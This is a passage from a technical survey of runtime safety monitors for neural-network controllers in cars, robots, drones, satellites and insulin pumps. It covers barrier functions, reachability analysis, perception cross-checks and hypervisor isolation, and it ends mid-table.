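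The rule tests the present state, not the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues explain that guaranteeing stability requires a one-step prediction, because a single wrong command could move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the backup cannot recover. They omit the prediction because time and computing resources are tightly limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They add that such a jump never happened in their extensive experiments.

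The second reason is stronger than the first. With a linear model of four variables, predicting one step takes about 20 multiplications, as many as computing xᵀPx, so it would probably add less than a microsecond. A more accurate nonlinear prediction would take longer. The small ellipsoid provides a margin. Nesti and colleagues simulated the backup from many points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the backup recovered every time. They acknowledge that sampling cannot prove recovery from every state.

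In the reported switch, the network drove the pendulum towards instability after a strong push. The monitor then switched to the backup, which brought the rod close to upright before the network resumed. This is useful evidence that the backup can recover from a push the network can't handle, but it is a single demonstration, and it doesn't involve a network that issues a harmful command in undisturbed operation. The missing prediction would matter most when the network suddenly issues a wrong command.

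### Barrier functions

A control barrier function B gives each state a number that is zero or positive in the region the system must stay in and negative in unsafe states. The monitor limits how fast this number may fall. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state the condition for systems in which the command enters linearly:

∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

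Here f(x) is how the state would change without a command, and g(x)u is the effect of the command. The first term is therefore the rate at which B changes. The function α is zero when B is zero and rises with B. When the system is far from the boundary, B may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. (For the underlying theory, Winther and Fredriksen refer to a 2019 paper on control barrier functions by Ames and colleagues.)

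For the car, ignoring the brake delay, B can be the distance left over after braking, d − v²/12. If α(B) is simply B per second and u is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

v(1 + u/6) ≤ d − v²/12

At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the truck, the car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At the same speed, it must brake by at least 1 metre per second squared when it is 50 metres away, at least 4 at 40 metres, and the full 6 at 33.3 metres. The car therefore starts to slow down earlier than with the one-step test, but more gently. A smaller α would make it start even earlier.

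A safety filter can also use the inequality to replace the network's command with the closest one that satisfies it, instead of switching to a backup. If the network commands a constant speed at 50 metres, the filter brakes at 1 metre per second squared and leaves the steering unchanged.

If the model is right and some available command always satisfies the condition, the system never leaves the region where B is zero or positive. For the car, full braking always satisfies the condition. For a nonlinear machine with limited motors or brakes, finding a valid B is still an open problem, according to Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They add that the search for the closest safe command can take too long or find none, and that small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the filter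 on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

### Checking a neural certificate at run time

Because barrier functions are difficult to find by hand, researchers have started to train neural networks, called neural certificates, to serve as them. A neural certificate proves nothing until someone has verified that it meets the conditions for a barrier function, and the work of verification grows quickly with the size of the network. Henzinger and colleagues used an existing tool to verify certificates for a satellite approaching another. Verification took 50 seconds for a certificate with two hidden layers of eight neurons, but was still unfinished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

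The monitor verifies only the part of the state space that the satellite could enter soon, instead of all of it. With 100 grid points per variable, covering six variables takes 100⁶, or a trillion, points, whereas a single path through the same space takes only about 100. The satellite's exact path is unknown, so the monitor computes a cone of all the states that the satellite could reach with any thrust its engines can produce. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the boundary that lies within the cone. The certificate uses a type of neuron that makes it linear within each small region of states, so checking each region requires only a set of linear inequalities.

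The satellite keeps moving while the monitor runs its check. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor warns early enough if each check finishes within one observation interval and looks two intervals further ahead than the emergency response takes. If a car needs 3.6 seconds to stop and takes measurements every 0.1 seconds, its monitor would have to look 3.8 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds.

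The satellite's state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Checking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. Full verification had shown that a certificate with 16 layers was invalid. On 323 simulated paths, the monitor found violations of this certificate on 5 when it checked 4 seconds ahead and on 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The violations are flaws somewhere within the cone that the satellite might never have reached, so checking further ahead finds more flaws but also causes more unnecessary interventions. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks take longer near the boundary, where a quick answer matters most, and that a satellite already close to leaving the region may not be able to respond in time.

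### Computing every possible next state

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from its present state, or from a range of states if the measurements are uncertain. Nesti and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Bak and colleagues for this approach.

For a single step, the calculation can be simple. Suppose the distance sensor reads 45 metres and may be off by 1 metre, while the speedometer reads 20 metres per second and may be off by 0.5. If the car holds its speed for 0.1 seconds, the smallest possible gap is 44 − 2.05, or 41.95 metres. At 20.5 metres per second, the car needs 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor can accept the command. If the next distance reading is 43 metres, the smallest possible gap would be 39.95 metres, and the monitor must reject the command.

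Predicting further ahead depends on commands the network has not issued yet. Henzinger and colleagues allow for every command within known limits, which makes the range of possible states wide. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) instead computes the lowest and highest command the network could give for any measurement within the sensors' error. It uses these to derive lower and upper bounds on each state variable one step ahead. If every state within these bounds is safe, the next state is safe. Otherwise the result is undecided, because the next state may be dangerous or the bounds may just be too wide. The method needs access to the network's weights and known limits on noise and disturbances.

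The ranges also tend to grow from step to step. A computer usually encloses the possible states in a simple shape such as a box, which includes some states that cannot occur. The next step starts from the whole box, so the excess accumulates. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it makes the monitor switch to the backup too early. More complicated shapes fit more tightly but take longer to compute. Lan and colleagues note that engineers have therefore usually done reachability analysis before operation, when they don't yet know the disturbances the system will meet.

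Jäger and colleagues split the work between the two stages. Their parcel-delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The model has two variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and the error in its heading. Whether the backup can return the robot to the path also depends on how sharply the path bends. The researchers divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and computed a recoverable region for each one in advance, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one version of the backup.

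During operation, the monitor estimates which bends the robot might meet while it recovers, and accepts a predicted state only if it is recoverable on every one of them. On a gentle left-hand bend, it can accept states that would be unrecoverable only on a sharp right-hand one. The network therefore keeps control for longer than it would if one recoverable region had to cover all bends. The weak point is the estimate of the bend, because fitting it over a long stretch of path smooths out sensor noise but can also hide a sharp turn. The monitor may then accept a state from which the backup cannot recover.

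### Checking a stored backup plan

The black-box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues checks a complete plan on every pass instead of computing the recoverable set. The backup controller produces the plan, which starts with the network's command and continues with a way to reach safety. The monitor simulates the plan with a model of the system. If the simulated system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a condition that can safely continue forever, such as a standstill, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check or arrives too late, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

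Suppose the car is 42 metres from the truck and the network outputs a command to hold 20 metres per second. The plan is to hold speed for 0.1 seconds and then brake. The car would begin braking at 40 metres and stop 0.7 metres short of the truck, so the monitor accepts and stores the plan. On the next pass, at 40 metres, the network again outputs a command to hold speed. Under the new plan, the car would begin braking at 38 metres and hit the truck at about 4 metres per second. The monitor rejects the new plan, and the car brakes according to the stored one.

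Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the network and the backup controller produce, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A bad backup causes the monitor to reject more plans, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Engineers therefore don't need to verify the backup beforehand, which the original Simplex architecture requires. However, the monitor has more to compute, and engineers need a way to recognise a plan that is safe forever. Recognising one is easy for a car that can stop but harder for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

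In the first test, robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected a plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the limit of 1.7. In a run with seven robots, the researchers deliberately let the backup produce an unsafe plan, and the stored plan kept the robots apart.

The second test used simulated F-16 aircraft. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, which Mehmood and colleagues had adapted from two aircraft to many. Without plan checking, three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With it, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. Four aircraft stayed safe either way, but they kept more than 5,300 feet apart without plan checking. With it, they came as close as 1,600 feet and their routes were disturbed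 much less. With 15 aircraft, there was a collision without plan checking, while plan checking kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The aircraft test used plain look-ahead simulation, which computes one future from one starting state. Simulation can run almost any model, including ordinary program code, and can handle systems too large and irregular for reachability analysis. Its result applies only to that one future. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 40 metres away, a simulation shows it stopping just in time. At 5.8, it would need 40.5 metres and would hit the truck. The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is likewise weak evidence about real aircraft in gusty air. Engineers can repeat the simulation with different values, but the runs may miss the combination that causes an accident.

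For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also tried reachability analysis, which can account for uncertainty. They first allowed for errors in the measured state and then for disturbances at every step. Checking a plan for seven robots took at most about 2 milliseconds because the robots' equations are linear.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the model, and tests on the parcel robot show how much this limitation can matter. Jäger and colleagues tested the monitor by reversing the steering commands for three seconds. They first ran 4,000 simulations with the same equations they had used to compute the recoverable regions. In every run, predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path, and the largest deviation was 0.98 metres.

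The physical robot was tested with injected faults on circular paths of three curvatures, using three versions of the backup. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, the robot exceeded the 1-metre limit in all nine combinations, with maximum deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. With ten steps, it still exceeded the limit in two combinations, deviating by up to 1.11 metres. With 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, it never deviated by more than 0.68 metres.

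In the model, the wheels do not slip and the robot reaches a new speed or turning rate at once. A real robot takes time to respond, so it has moved beyond the predicted state by the time the backup's command takes effect. Predicting further ahead compensates by making the monitor switch earlier. A car has the same problem. If its brakes take 0.8 seconds to respond instead of 0.3, it needs 49.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The one-step test rejects a command to hold speed only when the gap is below 41.3 metres, which is too late, while a six-step test rejects it below 51.3 metres, which is early enough.

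A longer prediction adds a safety margin but doesn't prove safety, because the engineers have to know roughly how wrong the model is. Jäger and colleagues found the right length by experiment and suggest adding slip and delay to the model instead. Their final test, on an urban track with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, used 12 steps, although only 15 had worked in every earlier combination. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs, with about one intervention per run. The network drove well enough that these runs tested the monitor only lightly.

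The table compares the computing time of four of the methods. The studies used different computers, and the pendulum figure covers only the calculation of xᵀPx.

| Method and system | State variables | Computing time per check | Time between control decisions | Allowance for model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | 4 | Under 0.0004 ms | 4 ms | Small ellipsoid, sampled with parameters varied by 5% |
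| Precomputed regions, parcel robot (Jäger and colleagues) | 2 | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms at most | 50 ms | Longer prediction, tuned by experiment |
| Neural certificate, satellite (Henzinger and colleagues) | 6 | Under 16 ms on average | 100 ms | None in the test |
| Reachability analysis of a plan, seven robots (Mehmood and colleagues) | 28 | 1.5 to 2 ms | 300 ms | Fixed limits on measurement errors or disturbances |

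Computing time depends less on the number of variables than on the kind of equations. Reachability analysis of 28 variables took 2 milliseconds with linear equations, while the parcel robot, with only two variables but nonlinear equations, needed more than an hour and a half of preparation. Fifteen F-16s have 240 variables and nonlinear equations, so Mehmood and colleagues simulated them instead. Their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated all 15 in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time and cover about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. That is probably too short for a plan that has to last until all the aircraft are moving apart, so a real system would need faster code or several processors.

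### Predictors learned from data

Some systems have no reliable equations for predicting their behavior. Blood sugar, for example, depends on meals, insulin and the patient's own body, so engineers may train a network on past data to predict it. *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) distinguishes this kind of predictive monitoring, which anticipates danger, from shielding, which blocks unsafe commands.

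Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, applied predictive monitoring to type 1 diabetes. Their monitor uses the last 30 minutes of glucose readings, meals and insulin doses to predict blood sugar for the next 30. It makes each prediction 30 times, randomly dropping connections in the network, and uses the spread of the results to compute a range that should contain 95% of the predicted values. It compares this range with the limits of 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. For example, a predicted range of 40 to 65 is 5 to 30 below the lower limit, which the monitor reports as −30 to −5.

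The response depends on the worst case. If blood sugar in that case is more than 20 below the lower limit, the pump stops its steady supply of insulin. If it is closer to the limit, the pump reduces the supply by a fifth. If there is a risk of high blood sugar, the pump increases the supply by a fifth or by half. The same controller keeps working with adjusted doses, whereas a Simplex system would switch to a verified backup.

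Dong and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated patients. Using the whole predicted range instead of only the average prediction increased the average warning time from 1.2 to 23.0 minutes for adults, from 9.2 to 23.1 for adolescents and from 10.6 to 18.7 for children. Accuracy, on a standard score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.54 to 0.93 for adults but fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for adolescents, whose blood sugar varied most.

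In a simulated week of treatment, the share of time patients spent within the limits rose from 90.9% to 96.3% for adults, from 80.9% to 85.2% for adolescents and from 63.6% to 74.8% for children. All three gains were statistically significant. The number of dangerous episodes also fell in each group, but only the drop for adults was significant. With ten patients per group, the test could easily have missed a real improvement in the other two.

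A learned predictor needs no equations and can predict far ahead, but it offers the weakest guarantee. The 95% range describes the network's own predictions, and nothing ensures that the patient's blood sugar will stay inside it. The simulator that produced the training data also provided the test patients, so the results do not show how accurate the predictor would be for a real patient who exercises or falls ill. Feng reports a similar limitation in an evaluation of city services, where a monitor that accounted for the spread of predictions still missed 189 violations, compared with 267 for one that ignored it.

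The response also has to work within the warning time. A pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove insulin already delivered. The simulated children had an average of only 13 minutes' warning of low blood sugar, and they still spent 19.3% of the week below the lower limit, down from 29.4%.

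## Keeping the monitor independent of the network

Every check on distance or stopping requires the positions of obstacles. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* that methods for checking a car's planned movements, including RSS, rely on input from a perception system. If that input is the network's object list, the network's errors also affect the monitor.

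In the overturned-truck scene, all three networks miss the truck, so the list is empty. The monitor does its arithmetic correctly on every pass, but with no listed obstacle within the stopping distance of 39.3 metres, it accepts the command to hold speed. About a second later, the car passes the last point from which it could stop, and two seconds after that it hits the truck at 20 metres per second.

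A smaller error can also make the monitor switch too late. If the networks detect the truck but place it 10 metres too far away, a monitor set to switch at 44 metres switches when the truck is really 34 metres away, and the car hits it at 8 metres per second.

The monitor therefore needs its own evidence about the scene, and its software has to keep working whatever happens to the network's software.

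### A separate sensor with simple processing

The most direct remedy is to give the monitor a sensor that measures distance without a neural network. A lidar does this by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. In the truck scene, it would detect a solid surface 60 metres ahead, and the monitor could switch to the backup 0.8 seconds later, 44 metres away from it.

Nesti and colleagues give several reasons for basing a monitor on lidar instead of a camera. Lighting and perspective affect camera images, and distances estimated from those images have larger errors. Certified lidars are also available, and processing their data does not necessarily require a trained component.

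The extra sensor must be able to trigger the backup by itself. In the Williston crash, the Tesla's radar could not brake the car for an object the camera had missed.

Simple processing has difficulty separating obstacles from the road, speed bumps, bridges and overhanging branches, because a lidar receives reflections from all of them. A monitor that treated every reflection as an obstacle would brake even on an empty road, but one that discards too many reflections may miss the truck.

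### Comparing the object list with a map of occupied space

A monitor can also use its own sensor data to check the network's object list, so the car still benefits from the network's more detailed perception. The monitor builds an occupancy grid by dividing the ground around the car into squares and estimating from lidar measurements whether something solid occupies each one. If something occupies a square that no object on the list covers, the network has probably missed it.

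*Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to keep the road surface out of the grid without losing obstacles. The monitor arranges the lidar points like the pixels of a picture, with the lowest laser beam in the bottom row. It then moves up each column, calculating the slope from one point to the next. It treats the points as road as long as the slope stays below about 5 degrees, and treats a steeper rise as the start of an obstacle.

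Each point then gets an obstacle score. Points clearly above the road, but too low for the car to pass underneath, score 1. Points on the road or high overhead score 0, and unclear points score in between. The side of an overturned truck rises steeply from the road, so most of its points should score 1 whatever the truck looks like.

The monitor keeps every point that scores above 0.9. For points that score between 0.5 and 0.9, it uses two trained networks, one that processes lidar data and one that labels camera images. The networks can only add unclear points to those the monitor already keeps, so their errors cannot hide an obvious obstacle.

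Buerkle and colleagues at Intel tested the monitor with PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, on recordings of real drives. They counted only the 3,046 objects that were on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. The table shows the results for the network alone and after the monitor corrected the network's list of objects.

| Network's confidence threshold | Missed by the network | Network's false alarms | Missed with the monitor | False alarms with the monitor |
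|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

By itself, the monitor found 99.87% of the objects, missing 4, and 98.1% of its detections were real, with 59 false alarms. Other cars mostly hid the four missed objects, and in each case the monitor had detected a nearer car. Some of the network's misses were more dangerous. At a threshold of 0.3, it missed a cyclist in plain view. Raising the threshold to 0.4 made it miss a whole truck directly ahead, but the monitor detected both the cyclist and the truck.

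This is good evidence that a monitor can catch conspicuous misses, but the test is too small to show how often the monitor would miss something on the road. The monitor missed no clearly visible object among about 3,000, but its true miss rate could still be about one in 1,000. The 36-metre zone is also shorter than the 39.3 metres that the car in the truck scene needs to stop. Lidar points lie further apart at greater distances, so the results may not hold at 60 metres.

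The monitor's good balance between misses and false alarms depends partly on the trained networks inside it. The slope and height rule alone missed 15 objects and gave 41 false alarms. Keeping all the unclear points reduced the misses to 4 but increased the false alarms to 539. With the two networks, the monitor also missed 4 objects but gave only 59 false alarms. However, the 11 additional detections are only as trustworthy as those networks. PointPillars and the monitor also used the same lidar, so a lidar fault would affect both.

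The false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind a car on a wet road, and roadside plants where the map was inaccurate. Buerkle and colleagues do not give the number of false alarms per hour of driving, so the figures do not show how often a car would brake unnecessarily.

A grid shows where objects are at one moment, but not how fast they are moving. The 2021 version therefore included a plausibility check, which predicts each object's next position from its reported speed and heading. If the next reported position does not match the prediction, or reaching it would require an impossible acceleration, the monitor flags an error. To test both checks, Buerkle and colleagues added errors to correct object lists, mostly in a simulator, instead of using a network's real mistakes.

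With squares half a metre wide, the grid detected over 90% of constant position errors of 0.7 metres or more that placed the object too far away. Errors that place an object too close are harder to detect, but they usually just make the car more cautious. On real lidar recordings, the detection rate levelled off at about 90% because other objects hid some of the targets. The grid raised no false alarms until noise in the object positions exceeded about 0.3 metres, and the plausibility check's false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5%.

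Speed errors were harder to detect. The plausibility check reliably caught brief errors above 2 metres per second, but it reliably caught constant errors only above 6 metres per second. Smaller constant errors can still be dangerous. In the earlier RSS example, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the rear car had to stay 34.1 metres behind. If the network reported the front car's speed as 25 metres per second, the calculated gap would fall to 20.0 metres.

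The two checks together took about 30 milliseconds on the kind of modest processor that manufacturers can certify for safety functions. That is fast enough for a car that updates its perception 10 to 20 times a second.

### Consistency checks between modules

Cars with several types of sensor already produce several lists of detected objects, which a monitor can compare. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tried this in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Separate modules detected obstacles with a camera, a lidar and a radar, and a fourth module merged their results.

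The monitor ran 18 tests, each comparing two modules' outputs for the area both covered. A test failed if the modules reported different numbers of obstacles, gave positions for the same obstacle that were at least 2.5 metres apart, or labelled it differently. A single failed test showed only that at least one of the two modules was probably wrong, so the monitor used the pattern of failed and passed tests to work out which one.

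The ten test scenes included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road. In detecting that something was wrong, most of the methods achieved over 90% precision (fewer than one alarm in ten was false) and over 80% recall (they missed fewer than a fifth of the faults). Identifying the faults was harder. The method with the best overall accuracy achieved 85% precision and 67% recall, and took less than a millisecond per check. Any significant difference from the true scene counted as a fault, even if it was harmless, so these figures do not measure how many accidents the monitor would prevent.

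In another scene, the method succeeded and then failed within seconds. A deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their lists agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

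Antonante and colleagues repeated the scene ten times in different light and weather. The monitor raised no false alarms, and the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision. They suggest that the monitor should also take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to have vanished just because it has left a sensor's field of view.

Antonante and colleagues acknowledge that, like a vote, the method cannot catch an error that all the compared modules share. The monitor is guaranteed to identify up to three simultaneous faults, but only if a comparison always fails when just one of the two outputs is wrong. A missed truck counts as two faults, one in the module and one in its output, so if two modules miss it, there are four faults and the guarantee no longer applies.

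### The rover that slows down near obstacles

Besides the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used their design to drive a small rover along a corridor. The course was about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, with a right turn, a left turn and a few obstacles. A lidar scanned the surroundings ten times a second. The trusted part of the software discarded all points higher than the rover, which is half a metre tall, and reduced the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

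The network received these three distances and set the rover's speed and rate of turn. It had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and about 10,700 parameters, far fewer than networks that interpret camera images. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, gaining points for moving forward and reaching the end, and losing 100 points for a collision. The rover used its camera only to detect a QR code at the end of the corridor.

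The monitor used only the lidar distances and defined three zones by how close an obstacle was. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. Outside the zones, the network's command went through unchanged. The zones form a safety envelope rather than a computed recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues set the limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor.

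To check the zones, they drove the rover towards a wall with the main controller commanding a constant speed close to the rover's maximum, about 3 metres per second. The monitor reduced the speed limit in steps, and the rover stopped without hitting the wall. The zones had to include room for braking because the rover took time to slow down after each new limit.

In another test, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. At the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, a rover moves 10 centimetres in that time before it starts to brake.

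Nesti and colleagues then doubled the network's output, which raised the top speed to 2 metres per second. They describe this as a simulated cyber-attack, but the monitor would have the same task if the network itself commanded too high a speed. The rover weaved between the walls, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The monitor limited the rover's speed in both turns and on part of the straight, and the rover reached the end without a safety stop.

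The tests show that a few distance limits can contain an excessive speed command whatever its cause. They are weaker evidence about wrong perception, because the network and the monitor used the same three distances and a lidar error would have affected both. The study used one small network without a vote or confidence check, so it did not test redundant networks that are confident but wrong.

The safety margins were also uneven, because Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small to avoid many unnecessary stops in such a narrow corridor. They justify the small zones by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, but the run with doubled output exceeded that limit. They recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but do not give a collision rate over repeated runs.

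### Separating the software on one computer

An independent sensor is of little use if the network's software can interfere with the monitor. Networks usually run on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, with large libraries from many developers. This software can crash, slow down other programs or give an attacker a way in.

Running the monitor on a second computer would avoid much of this. However, duplicate hardware adds weight, cost and power consumption, which is a problem for a drone (Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues, 2023, *Supporting AI-powered real-time cyber-physical systems on heterogeneous platforms via hypervisor technology*). The link between the computers is also usually slower than communication on a single chip, and it can fail.

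The drone and the rover therefore use a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, beneath two operating systems, and gives each its own processor cores, memory and devices. If the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over, it cannot write to the monitor's memory. The hypervisor can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, so heavy computation by the network does not starve the monitor. Rossolini, Abbasi and colleagues, in *Research on Trustworthy and Secure AI at the RETIS Lab, SSSUP*, prefer this arrangement to a hypervisor that runs on top of an ordinary operating system because it is faster and more secure.

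On the rover, the trusted side controls the lidar and the motors, and the network's side has the camera and the internet connection. The two sides exchange data through two areas of shared memory. Each side can write to one area and can only read the other. The network's side cannot bypass the monitor because it has no access to the motors, and its commands take effect only if the trusted side passes them on.

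The drone's network and trusted side also use separate sensors. The network follows moving objects with a camera, while the trusted side uses two simple lidars, one pointing forward and one backward, to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The lidars protect the drone from obstacles ahead or behind that the network misses, but not from obstacles at its sides.

Communication between the two sides adds little delay. On the rover's computer, more than 99% of 10,000 round trips with a 64-byte message took 10 microseconds or less, a ten-thousandth of the 100-millisecond cycle. The whole exchange, including the network's calculation, consistently stayed within the cycle in 3,000 measurements. These measurements do not establish the longest possible delay. Nesti and colleagues warn that communication can take up a significant part of a much shorter cycle, such as the pendulum's 4 milliseconds.

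The engineering work was a bigger drawback. Nesti and colleagues report that a hypervisor requires specialised knowledge, configuration and tools. Both sides of the rover's software needed the same types of port, so the team had to divide the devices between the two sides, which complicated testing and debugging. The trusted side needed two of the four processor cores, while one had been enough for the pendulum. ROS2, a widely used software framework for robots, made it easier to connect the sensors and motors but sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The team needed several attempts to make the link between the two sides fast and reliable.

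The loss of computing power can be small. On the drone, reserving one of four cores for the trusted side reduced the network's average speed from 29.6 to 27.5 images per second. The hypervisor itself had a negligible effect.

Three of the rover study's authors have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The study's simulated attack changed the network's output through a channel built for the test, so it did not examine whether an attacker could break through the separation.

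### Treating a late output as a failure

Even with separate software, the network's command can arrive too late. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno explain in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a late command is based on old sensor data. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 10 metres in half a second, so a command that late may no longer suit the situation. Waiting for the command is also unsafe, because the car keeps moving.

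A watchdog timer therefore treats a missing output as a failure once the deadline passes. De Niza and colleagues add a small, verified program, which they call a temporal enforcer, that runs just before the deadline and issues a safe default command, such as telling a drone to hover. The system has to reserve time for the enforcer. If it needs 5 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond budget, the main program gets 95.

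The late command may still arrive, so the designers have to decide in advance whether the system should use or discard it. The right choice depends on the machine and on how old the data are.

de Niza and colleagues tested the enforcer on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. Their monitor checked commands with a general-purpose mathematical solver, and they could not guarantee how long it would take. When the solver took too long, the enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence. A monitor therefore needs a deadline as much as the network does.

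Cittadini and colleagues use a heartbeat, a pair of timestamps that the network's side sends every 4 milliseconds. One shows that Linux is still running, and the other shows when the tracking program last produced a new target position. The second is necessary because the tracking program can freeze while the rest of Linux keeps running. If the timestamps stop changing for a set number of checks, the trusted side makes the drone hover in place.

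The tracking program runs only about every 34 milliseconds, so the trusted side would interrupt normal operation if it reacted after one or two unchanged timestamps. If it waited for 25, it would take a tenth of a second to detect the failure.

### What the network and the monitor still share

Giving the monitor separate sensors and software does not make its failures fully independent of the networks' failures, and even a rare shared cause can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose the networks miss a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 encounters and the monitor does so once in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10 million encounters. If a shared cause also makes both miss it once in 100,000 encounters, that cause accounts for about 99% of their joint misses.

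Weather is one such cause, because dense fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. Antonante and colleagues included fog and rain in their simulations, but neither they nor Buerkle and colleagues measured how often bad weather disables both sensors. A monitor can reduce this risk if it can measure its sensor's reliable range. If fog cuts that range to 20 metres, the car in the truck scene can still stop in time at speeds up to about 13.8 metres per second, so the monitor could limit the car to that speed.

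Sharing a map with the network can also make the monitor less independent. In their test, Buerkle and colleagues considered only objects on the mapped road, and Antonante and colleagues' monitor checks only obstacles within 5 metres of a drivable lane. This avoids many false alarms from walls and plants. But if the map puts the road in the wrong place and the network uses the same map, both the network and the monitor may ignore a truck blocking the real road.

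The designers' assumptions can also affect both the network and the monitor. The rover's software ignores everything above half a metre because the rover can pass underneath. If someone later fitted a taller mast, the rover could drive it into the edge of a table, because the network and the monitor would both receive distances that showed a clear path. Separate processors and sensors would not prevent this error, but a review by engineers who had not worked on the original design might find it.

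Finally, the network and the monitor may depend on the same hardware and basic software. On the rover, both run on Ubuntu Linux, so an Ubuntu bug could affect both, although the trusted side uses a reduced version without internet access. On the drone, the trusted side uses a different, much smaller operating system, but one battery powers the computer, the sensors and the motors. A voltage drop could stop the network, the monitor and the backup together. A second computer with its own battery would keep the monitor running, but it would add the weight that Cittadini and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also could not save the drone if the motors had lost power.

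## Handing control to the backup and back again

After the monitor rejects a command, the system needs rules for switching to the backup controller and back. Engineers can write these rules as a state machine, which lists the system's states and the conditions for moving between them.

| State | What controls the machine | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The network, as long as its commands pass the monitor's check | Backup, if a command fails the check or arrives late |
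| Backup | The backup controller | Return, if the machine is well inside the recoverable set and the backup has run for a minimum time |
| Return | A mixture that shifts from the backup's commands to the network's | Normal, when the shift is complete, or backup, if a check fails |

Many systems skip the return state and switch straight back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides these systems into unlatched ones, which give control back as soon as the monitor's alarm clears, and latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a person's decision.

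The US Air Force's F-16s have carried a latched system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The main controller it monitors is the pilot. When it takes over, it holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then releases the controls. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

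Returning control is riskier when the main controller is a network that still misperceives the scene. Suppose the backup has stopped the car 5 metres short of the overturned truck. At zero speed the car is well inside the recoverable set, so an unlatched system returns control to the network. The network still detects no obstacle and accelerates, the monitor brakes again, and the car creeps towards the truck in jerks. The release condition should therefore also require that the network's proposed commands have passed the check for some time.

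### The time between a wrong output and corrected motion

The earlier stopping-distance calculation allowed 0.3 seconds between the monitor's decision and the brakes taking effect. The full delay starts before that decision, when the situation becomes dangerous, and the table divides it into steps, with plausible values for a car at 20 metres per second.

| Step | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
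| Waiting for the next sensor reading | Up to 0.10 s | 2 m |
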